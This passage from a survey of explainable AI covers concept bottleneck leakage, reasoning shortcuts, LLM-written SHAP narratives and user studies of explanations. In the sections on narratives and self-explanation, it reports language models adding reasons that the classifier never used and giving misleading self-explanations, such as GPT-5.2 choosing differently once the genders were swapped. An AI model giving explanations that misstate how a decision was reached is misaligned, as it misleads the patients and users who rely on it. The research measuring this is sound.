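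The step also lowers accuracy. A classifier that used the learned features directly got 91.3%, compared with 82.3% for the non-linear bottleneck. Training the bottleneck to imitate the direct classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%, but Tapli and colleagues caution that the imitation may bring in information not covered by the named concepts.

### How an accurate concept score can carry the class

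Leakage is information about the class that travels through the concept scores beyond what the concepts' names say. It can happen even when the concepts are sensible and the model predicts them well. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate this with two concepts and a class that is true if either concept is. Suppose that a clinic refers patients who have bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and that a model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

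| Bone spurs | Narrow joint space | Refer? | Score for "bone spurs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

A developer who checks the concept will count scores above 0.5 as "yes" and find the concept correct for every patient. But a cut-off of 0.25 gives the correct referral for every patient, so f can use this score alone. The patient in the second row is then referred because of bone spurs she doesn't have. If a radiologist corrects her score from 0.4 to 0, the model wrongly stops referring her.

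Joint training encourages this. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.4 slightly increases the concept error but reduces the class error, which lowers the total loss if λ is small. This is more likely to happen when the concepts leave out something important. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for "grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

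Researchers noticed leakage soon after Koh and colleagues' paper. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which pixels affected the concept scores and found that a score can be accurate without depending on the part of the picture the concept names. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributed leakage to the flexibility of soft scores, which can fall between "yes" and "no", but noted that hard yes/no concepts might leak too. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the class. A model with soft scores still reached high accuracy, while one with hard scores fell to about 0.5, as expected with unrelated concepts.

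### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that got over 99% of the concepts and 99% of the classes right. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was as accurate as a last layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

Their main measure compares a predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

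leakage = [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the four kinds of patient in the referral example are equally common, knowing whether a patient has bone spurs removes 38% of the uncertainty about the referral. The model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this leakage measure and the accuracy lost when all concepts are corrected ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

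*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measure to four designs. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.05, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the picture instead of from its concepts. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since the concepts may be clean but play no part in the decision.

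*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. Shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, and inserting the true concepts should not reduce it. The paper's own model passed both tests. The label-free concept bottleneck model, an influential design that takes its concepts from a language model, leaked strongly.

### Blocking the leak or accepting it

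The most direct remedy is to train f on true concepts and round g's scores to yes or no before passing them to f. Parisini and colleagues regard such a model as free of leakage by construction, but it can only be as good as its list of concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that added 500 unnamed numbers to the concepts identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training included an extra penalty for errors made when all the concepts are correct, so correcting its concepts still improved its predictions.

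Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs got the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two copies of the independent model with different random starting points. But 500 small weights can together have a large effect, and something must explain the 26 points of extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong if the aim is to explain the classifier. The 22 concepts may be too few to identify the bird, but a leak-free model uses nothing else, so they fully account for its output, including its mistakes. The leaky model identifies birds more accurately, but its explanations leave out part of what it used.

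Correcting concepts can make predictions worse if a user corrects only some of them, and few people will check every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models on the bird photographs with 50 concepts and Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections. A partly corrected set of concepts can be a combination that was absent from f's training data. Adding a penalty for each correction that makes a prediction worse reduced the share to 51.4% and the average worst-case harm by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

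### Five concepts per decision

Shi and colleagues' model limits leakage in another way, by letting only a few concepts affect each decision. It has one concept layer for pictures and another for text, so it can turn both a photograph and the words "barber chair" into scores for the same concepts. For each class, it multiplies the two sets of scores, concept by concept, and adds up the five largest products. It then predicts the class with the highest total.

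On four benchmarks, the model averaged 71.1% accuracy with five concepts, against 68.6% for the best earlier bottleneck model. With a larger underlying network it reached 81.9% on ImageNet, two points below a classifier that uses the same network without concepts. The gap was wider for birds (75.0% against 84.5%), where small details matter.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the top concepts are sufficient and necessary for the prediction. They kept only the concepts that contributed most, or removed only those, and compared the results with keeping or removing concepts chosen at random from those that had contributed positively. The ImageNet model's accuracy was 81.7% before any change.

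| Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The result for keeping five concepts is almost guaranteed, since the model never uses more than five per class. The three-concept row is more informative and shows that most decisions depend on very few concepts.

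These tests would give similar results if the concepts had random names. To check the names, Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4o the pictures that scored highest on each of 60 bird concepts. GPT-4o rated 67% of these pictures as matching the concept's name, compared with 31% of randomly chosen pictures, so the names are informative but often don't fit even the highest-scoring pictures.

Correcting the concept scores gave mixed results. Moderately raising the scores of concepts the detector had found in a picture increased ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while raising the scores of randomly reassigned concepts lowered it slightly. Some of this gain may be artificial. If the detector processed the test pictures like the training pictures, it looked only for concepts listed for the true class, so the corrections also revealed information about that class. When Shi and colleagues instead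 replaced all the scores with the detector's yes/no labels, accuracy fell to 49.4%. They attribute this to missing labels and to the loss of information about how strongly each concept is present. Both explanations are plausible, but leakage would also produce such a drop.

### A list has no axioms

A concept set has no axioms, so a model can give high scores to both "male" and "pregnant", or recognise a school but no building. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured how often the second error happens. On a collection of scene photographs, when a label-free model activated a specific concept, it failed to activate the corresponding general one 37% of the time. The paper's own model, which uses a geometry suited to hierarchies, reduced this to 16%.

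A reasoner with the axiom "every school is a building" would reduce it to zero. The reasoner could also replace "school" with "building" in an explanation for a reader who wants less detail, which a flat list doesn't allow. In their third question, Shi and colleagues ask the language model for broader categories, and it returns "fish" and "animal" for a tench, but their program adds these to the list without recording that a fish is an animal.

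*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has the developer draw a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes, and the model restricts the flow of information to match. This can stop an irrelevant concept from affecting a class directly. The graph expresses much less than an ontology, because an arrow from "school" to "building" allows the first to influence the second but doesn't mean that one implies the other.

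Axioms have a cost as well. If g wrongly detects a school, the reasoner will add a building that isn't there either.

### The right class from the wrong concepts

A model can obey strict logical rules and get every class right without learning the right concepts, so the rules can't reliably replace expensive concept labels. Researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines it as a case where a model fits the class labels as well as any model could but has not learned the true concepts.

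*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses pictures of two handwritten digits, where the class is whether their sum is odd or even. If the developer builds in the rules of arithmetic and labels only the class, the network could learn to read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, 2 as 3 and 3 as 2, and so on. Each swap changes whether a digit is odd or even, and the two changes cancel out in the sum. The model would then get every class right and every digit wrong. For a picture of a 2 and a 4, its explanation would be that 3 and 5 add up to 8, which is even.

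Concept bottleneck models have a further problem because they usually learn f as well. Suppose the training pictures include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. If odd counts as 1 and even as 0, subtracting the second from the first gives the correct answer for all of these pictures, but −1 for the missing combination. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which a model must learn both the right concepts and the right rule. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several countermeasures combined.

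Concept labels help against the swapped digits, while more training pictures with only the original kind of label would not, since the wrong reading fits those too. Sometimes a few concept labels are enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a single labelled picture of each digit to rule out the swap. Digits are an easy case because one 4 looks much like another. Bone spurs vary far more from knee to knee, so a radiologist would probably have to label many x-rays before anyone could trust the concept's name.

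## Language models that put explanations into domain words

Most of the methods so far need a person to supply the domain's words through an ontology, a mapping or labelled pictures. A large language model already has the vocabulary of medicine, banking and film from its training text. Developers can use this vocabulary by asking the model to propose concepts for a bottleneck model. They can also have an ordinary explainer such as SHAP compute scores for a separate classifier, then have the language model rewrite the scores as prose. Or they can use the language model as the classifier and ask it to explain its own answer.

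### From scores to sentences

A SHAP score of +0.135 for "duration" doesn't tell the language model whether the loan was long or short, so the prompt has to contain more than the scores. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a prompt with five parts:

1. What the data are and what the classifier predicts.
2. What a SHAP score means.
3. The person's feature values, each with a description and the average or distribution among people who got the favourable decision, plus the predicted probability and the decision threshold.
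4. The three features with the largest scores.
5. Instructions on content and style.

For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the resulting text begins with the refusal and the estimated 70% credit risk. It gives the loan length as the most influential factor, since the applicant asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged around 18. The low checking account balance comes next, and the text adds that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The average for approved applicants is the kind of reference value that the heart-surgery clinicians wanted, but it came from the prompt, so someone still had to calculate it.

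*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that does something similar. A developer can give each feature a readable name and a description, add background about the application, and choose the output language and the reader's level ("general" or "expert"). The package sends all this to ChatGPT with the scores and a picture of the SHAP plot. If the developer leaves out the descriptions, ChatGPT has to guess what the features mean. Given some background, it can work out that "MedInc" means median income.

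That guess is possible only because "MedInc" abbreviates real words, unlike "image_embedding_973". Rewriting therefore helps most with features that have an ordinary meaning but an obscure name, and these were already the easiest to fix.

### Reasons that the scores don't contain

Dwiyanti and colleagues tested their package on a classifier that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. One patient had a high level of the enzyme GGT, which raised the predicted probability by 0.20. This was correct in the generated text, which also linked the level to possible liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The classifier's inputs don't include alcohol use. A doctor might make the same remark, but a patient who reads it in an explanation of the prediction could easily conclude that the classifier had labelled her a drinker.

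A SHAP score gives the size of a feature's contribution but not the reason for it, so a language model that turns scores into a story has to get the reasons from elsewhere. For the film recommender, the scores were 0.42 for the cast, 0.15 for each rating and 0 for the budget. A language model might turn them into "With no stars to distract from the story, this film has won over critics and audiences alike". This invented sentence mentions the right features in the right order, but the recommender has no data about the story, and its output would be the same if the story were dull.

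Other errors occur when the model misreads its input. In early experiments, ChatGPT sometimes confused the SHAP plot's symbols for the average output over the whole dataset and the output for this patient. Dwiyanti and colleagues now include a "guard prompt" that defines the symbols and states that a prediction is not a diagnosis. This makes such mistakes less likely, but the package does not check the finished text.

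The errors may also affect some people more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements, so social groups in which those values were more common got less faithful explanations. The researchers also included a protected attribute, such as sex or race, in the prompt and changed only that attribute. Although the classifiers had never used these attributes, the explanations covered less or sounded more negative for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that people associate with worse outcomes. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in faithfulness, and leaving protected attributes out of the prompt mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone.

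### Checking a text against the scores

Some of these errors are easy to catch automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a language model to extract from a text each feature's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table. One text about a student's chances of passing an exam got all three wrong. It gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, described weekend drinking as raising the chance of passing when it lowered it, and swapped the order of two features.

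The program lists the errors, the language model revises the text, and the cycle repeats. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with a detected error fell from 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four batches, so there was a lot to correct. They also tried adding a language model that suggested improvements to the flow of the text, but this made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets.

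The check is sometimes wrong because its language model can extract the wrong information from an ambiguous sentence. Having five language models vote on each extraction improved the results for four of the five systems tested. The check also counts vague values as correct, such as "many absences" where the table has a number.

A bigger problem is that the check covers only what is in the table. *How good is my story?* (2024), an earlier paper that used the same kind of check, also extracts the assumptions a language model adds, but the SHAP table contains nothing to compare them with. The paper instead tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. He and Martens found perplexity uninformative when they repeated the test. It would be a poor guide even if it worked better, because "high GGT can come from alcohol" is a predictable sentence whether or not the classifier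 has any information about alcohol.

Coverage measures how much an explanation leaves out, which a check for false additions misses, but it doesn't detect the additions themselves. *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, produced texts that covered 94% of the total weight of the SHAP scores, so they left out little but could still have added false reasons. The texts scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output.

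A text that matches the table can be no more faithful than the table's scores. If a correlation in the data leads SHAP to attribute the prediction to the film's low budget, an accurate rewrite will do the same.

### How readers rated the texts

Readers generally like these texts better than charts. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors how well they understood three versions of the liver explanation. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

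| | SHAP plot | Plot with a generic text | Plot with a ContextualSHAP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

For laypeople, most of the improvement came from having any text at all. They still rated the ContextualSHAP text only slightly above the midpoint, and gave it only 2.6 for relevance to their knowledge and background. The doctors could already read the plot and wanted something short. Seven people are far too few to settle anything, and they rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it.

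Comparing the two texts comes closer than most studies to isolating the effect of domain vocabulary. But the texts differ in background information and the level of reader they are written for, as well as in feature names, so the vocabulary may not be what helped.

*Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) has the language model estimate the scores too. The classifier sorts data from activity trackers into "positive" and "negative" well-being. The prompt contains a few inputs with their LIME scores, and the language model produces scores for a new input and a paragraph for non-experts. Averaged over 20 inputs, the correlation between Llama 3's ranking of the features and LIME's was 0.01 without examples, 0.91 with one example and 0.92 with several.

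The jump after a single example is a little suspicious, because the language model could do well by copying the example if LIME ranks the features in much the same way for most inputs. Comparing its output with the example's ranking would show whether it did. Either way, the language model never runs the classifier, so it can't detect when the classifier treats a new input differently. Paraschou and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet support features without a real-world meaning, such as those produced by dimensionality reduction.

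They tested the paragraphs on 56 people, 39 of them from science and engineering fields. "Pragmatic quality" combined ratings of how supportive, easy, efficient and clear an explanation was, on a scale from −3 to 3. At first, 25 people saw only a LIME chart and rated it 0.17 on average, while the other 31 saw only a paragraph and rated it 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone then saw both, and the averages became −0.16 for LIME and 1.00 for the paragraph, a significant difference. The side-by-side ratings show a clear preference for the paragraph, but the first comparison is closer to real use, where people see only one explanation.

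Smooth wording can also hide a problem. One of the published paragraphs attributes a person's negative well-being to low activity "on Thursday at 4 o'clock", although they had spent 287 minutes in "zone 1". The 287 minutes are presumably a daily total, since they exceed an hour.

### What simplification leaves out

Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025), in *MAINLE*, divide the work among four programs, which they call agents:

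1. A language model collects the input and its class from the user.
2. LORE, the rule-based explainer from the GDPR study, builds a small surrogate tree for inputs similar to this one.
3. A language model turns the tree into a detailed text.
4. Another language model simplifies the text and answers follow-up questions.

Twenty-five people with varying knowledge of machine learning rated the detailed and the simplified text from 1 to 5:

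| | Detailed | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Free of technical jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Simple | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Concise | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Complete | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement on all criteria, but completeness fell slightly. Both texts came from MAINLE, so the ratings don't compare it with a chart or with LORE's own rules.

Simplifying an explanation can remove important information. In a classification of iris flowers, "petal length greater than 2.26 cm" became "high". When one user asked what the class would be if the sepal width were low, the reply said the class could change to one of two other species if the width fell below "a certain threshold", but didn't give the threshold. LORE computes rules for this kind of question, but the reply didn't include one. The simplifying model also isn't told that the tree is a surrogate, so it presents the tree as the classifier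 itself.

Serafim and colleagues saw no errors from inaccurate surrogates or invented content in their experiments, but they advise against using such a system where safety is critical. Follow-up questions make checking harder, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chat system to discuss explanations of image classifiers, and used a detector to remove false statements from its training conversations. In a test, the detector classified 79.5% of sentences correctly. Its training data consisted of general statements about machine learning and explanation methods, such as whether LIME works with any model, so it can't check whether an answer fits the picture a user is asking about.

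### Fluency against information

People may like an explanation and still learn little about the model from it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much different explanations help predict a model's answers. The three models they studied answered questions about short passages rather than classifying inputs, but the comparison is directly relevant to rewriting explanations. An explainer selected the sentence that had most influenced an answer. One version of the explanation inserted that sentence into a fixed template, and another had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence as fluent prose. A different language model then predicted the answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation.

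| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The rewriting probably lost details that the template preserved. Fluent prose might help a human reader more than it helps a language model, but these results are no reason to assume that a smoother explanation is more informative.

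The last row is weaker support for letting a model explain itself than it appears, because Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own. The reasoning seems to help mostly by providing information about the passage, which helps predict any competent model's answers.

### Classifying and explaining at once

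When the language model is the classifier, the developer can ask it for an explanation in any format, without a separate explainer. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared five formats in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. They showed four language models one or five labelled pictures for each of two to four classes, then asked them to classify a new picture. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects.

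The most formal format used description logic, the family of languages to which DL-Lite belongs. The model had to write axioms that define each class by its visible features (the TBox), list the features it observed in the new picture (the ABox), and explain how the class follows. Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, three of which appear here:

| Required output | Accuracy | Specific | Names distinguishing features | Coherent |
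|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 93.8% | | | |
| Free text | 93.6% | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Description-logic axioms | 90.1% | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

If-then rules gave the most specific explanations but were slightly less accurate, while axioms did worst on every measure shown here. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the form of description logic but not how to express relevant visual detail in it.

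The fall in accuracy comes mostly from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. The claim that explaining is harder may therefore apply more to small models than to language models in general.

The scores agreed reasonably well with those of human raters on six of the nine criteria. Explanations that named distinguishing features more often accompanied correct answers. But the criteria cover only the picture, the wording or the format, not whether the model used the features it named. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues saw a model name the right flower species but give the wrong number of petals, so the stated petal count is very unlikely to have been a sound basis for the answer.

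Even well-written axioms could prove only that the class follows from the listed features, not that the model reached its answer that way. The justifications for the train classifier have the same limit.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a self-explanation is true of the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Suppose a language model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The test then goes as follows:

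1. Find a patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
2. Ask a second language model, the predictor, what the first one will decide about this patient. It sees the original case and decision, but no explanation.
3. Ask again with the explanation.
4. Get the first model's actual decision and compare.

Over many such pairs, this gives a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

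For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which means they removed 30% of its errors.

Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs from seven datasets. The explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. Average gains varied more by dataset, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

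An explanation could help simply because it contains good medical sense, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but the small drop also means that most of the gain came from information another model could supply without access to the first model's workings.

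Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which a reader could not have foreseen from the first explanation.

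### Comparison with a verified formula

The prediction test works for any classifier that people can run, and it can expose a false reason that matches the input and common sense. But it measures how good a model's explanations are on average, so a patient who gets a single explanation can't tell whether it is misleading. The developer could test that explanation on a few similar cases, but it might still fail on the next one.

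A program can prove that "CultMovie and BMovie" is sufficient for the classifier's decision, because the mapping determines exactly which inputs the formula covers. A sentence like "a charming film that found its audience" covers no definite set of inputs until someone defines "charming", so a program can't prove that it is sufficient.

Serafim and colleagues suggest pairing language models with symbolic reasoning in future work. For example, the language model could propose formulas over an ontology, and a solver could check them. For the film, the solver would reject "BMovie" and accept "CultMovie and BMovie". A fixed template could then put the accepted formula into words. If the language model rephrased the formula freely instead, it could again mention charm, which is not in the formula.

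This would save people the search for a good formula, but they would still need a trustworthy mapping and a classifier that a solver can analyse. They have neither when a language model classifies photographs, so they can only test its explanations on samples.

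## Whether people understand and decide better with concept explanations

A solver can prove that "CultMovie and BMovie" fits the film recommender, but not that a viewer will understand the phrase or choose better films after reading it. That takes experiments with people, and these experiments measure quite different things:

- Preference: which of two explanations people like better or find clearer
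- Self-rated understanding: how well people think they understand an explanation
- Correct use: whether people can apply an explanation as it is written
- Prediction: whether people can tell what the classifier will do with a new input
- Decision quality: whether people decide better with the explanation than without it

Suppose a viewer reads that a recommender suggests every cult B-movie. She may like this explanation, feel that she understands it, and correctly use it to pick the cult B-movies out of a list. But if she concludes that the recommender selects films for their low budgets, she will wrongly expect it not to suggest the same film with a large budget. Even if she could predict every recommendation, she wouldn't see better films if the recommendations were poor. People can also decide better without understanding the classifier, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights,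 which help users only because they reveal when the classifier is right.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a person may trust a system more after seeing an explanation, even without understanding how the system works. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent. We should expect some inconsistency if these are separate outcomes.

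### Reading a surrogate tree

Confalonieri and colleagues tested their surrogate trees, which favour features with general concepts in an ontology, on 63 volunteers. These were students, friends and acquaintances, 28 of whom had a PhD and 47 of whom already had some familiarity with decision trees. One group worked with trees about loans and the other with trees about heart disease. The trees came in three sizes, from both ordinary Trepan and Trepan Reloaded, and participants didn't know which was which. There were four tasks:

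1. Classification: follow the tree to find the class of a described case.
2. Inspection: judge a statement about the tree, for example that a woman's level of education can affect the decision.
3. Comparison: rate which of two trees of the same size is easier to understand.
4. Empowerment: name an action, if there is one, that would change the decision. One case was a man with three children whom the tree refuses a loan.

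| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43 s | 24 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28 s | 21 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Time | 117 s | 58 s |

In the comparison task, participants also found the small and medium trees from Trepan Reloaded easier. For large trees, this advantage was clear only in the loan domain. The Trepan Reloaded trees were slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage in the classification and inspection tasks remained after controlling for that difference.

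These are good results for preference, self-rated understanding and correct use, but answers counted as correct if they matched the tree. Trepan Reloaded's loan trees cannot include education, so a participant who answers that education has no effect is marked correct even if the neural network relies heavily on it. Participants never had to predict what the network would do.

The experiment also used only six pairs of trees, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between individual trees. One or two unusually awkward trees from ordinary Trepan could therefore account for much of the effect.

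Both kinds of tree in the experiment show the network's own input features, so the experiment didn't test whether translating those features into domain terms helps. The results suggest that people find trees easier when the algorithm prefers features with general concepts. To test translation, researchers would have to show people the same tree twice, once with the original features and once with domain terms.

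### Choosing an explanation and rating it

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, go further and change the classifier. They asked people to rate how understandable each feature was in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecom company and one about whether a patient smokes. Each feature got about 30 ratings. They then trained two classifiers per dataset. One used the five most informative features, and the other used the five rated most understandable from a shortlist of eight or nine informative features.

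For smoking, the first classifier used Gtp (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin. The second used age and weight instead of Gtp and creatinine. A program calculated SHAP scores and inserted the features into a fixed sentence pattern to explain, for example, that a customer will probably leave because the contract is month-to-month and the monthly charges are above average.

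Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was nearly the same with the most informative features as with the more understandable ones (75.4% and 75.3% for the telecom data, 75.4% and 75.5% for the medical data). A similar classifier averaged 83.1% with all 24 medical features, so limiting the explanations to five features probably lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points with either set. The telecom data showed no such loss.

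Sixty people then saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. Another 59 rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50.

| | Telecom | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of choosing the more understandable features | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| Advantage in separate ratings | 1.03 points | 0.08 points |

Both preferences were statistically significant, but neither difference in ratings was. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, and note that nobody has validated the rating scale. A small sample is a reasonable explanation for the telecom results, which are compatible with an advantage of up to 2.5 points. For the medical data, the confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about one point, although the preference was stronger there.

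The two results are compatible, because a forced choice shows which explanation people prefer but not by how much. If most people find one text even slightly clearer, most will choose it. Paraschou and colleagues' paragraphs also had a clearer advantage over LIME charts once people saw both. A patient normally gets only one explanation, so the separate ratings are closer to real use.

Neither group had to answer questions about what the explanations meant, so the experiment didn't test comprehension. It didn't test translating features into concepts either, because the second smoking classifier itself uses weight instead of creatinine. Building a classifier on readable features avoids mapping errors, because the explanation contains the classifier's own features. But it only works if there are readable features that are nearly as informative, and it can't explain a classifier that is already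 in use.

### Recognising a concept in a picture

Researchers working with pictures often test whether people can recognise the concepts in an explanation. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) take candidate concepts such as "yellow beak" from a language model and use an image-segmentation program to find them in pictures. They then compute a direction in the network's activations for each concept, and mark where the concept appears in a new picture and how much it contributed to the classification.

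In their experiment, 58 people looked at pictures with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts for the same class. They also described concepts in their own words. ACE and MCD are earlier methods that find concepts without starting from words:

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (guessing gives 20%) | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Recognisable concepts | 50% | 62% | 70% |
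| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on all four measures, so its concepts seem both recognisable and distinct. These measures are closely related but don't always give the same result. Participants matched far fewer of MCD's concepts than ACE's, but found MCD's no less recognisable.

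The participants didn't have to predict the classifier's output or make a decision with its help. A person can recognise a yellow beak without knowing what the network would do with a black-beaked bird. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a more demanding test, in which participants study 30 pictures with explanations and the model's decisions, then predict its decisions for new pictures without explanations. More accurate explanations may not be enough to improve such predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an earlier experiment on several image tasks that found no clear link between measures of an explanation's correctness and how well people predicted the model's output.

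People may also recognise a concept but miss what it implies about the model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the AI had used the background of a scene to decide. That is worrying, because a network that recognises aquatic animals by the sea behind them will fail when the background changes. A developer would see the word "sea" in the explanation as a warning, but an ordinary user may find it sensible.

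### Melanoma in a dermatologist's terms

The best-known test with domain experts concerns melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that in its early stages is hard to distinguish from a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 pictures with established criteria such as "thick reticular or branched lines". They call these criteria an ontology, although they are closer to a concept set. Their classifier predicts each criterion and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate the disease. The explanation names the criteria and outlines where they appear in the picture.

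The 116 clinicians first diagnosed pictures alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy in the three phases was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%. The improvement from the diagnosis was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the explanation was not.

With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was 12% higher than with the classifier's diagnosis alone, and their trust in the classifier was 18% higher. The classifier was no more reliable, since its diagnoses were the same in both phases. Some of the increase may have come from the clinicians having already diagnosed the same pictures in the second phase, or from the third phase also showing them how certain the classifier was.

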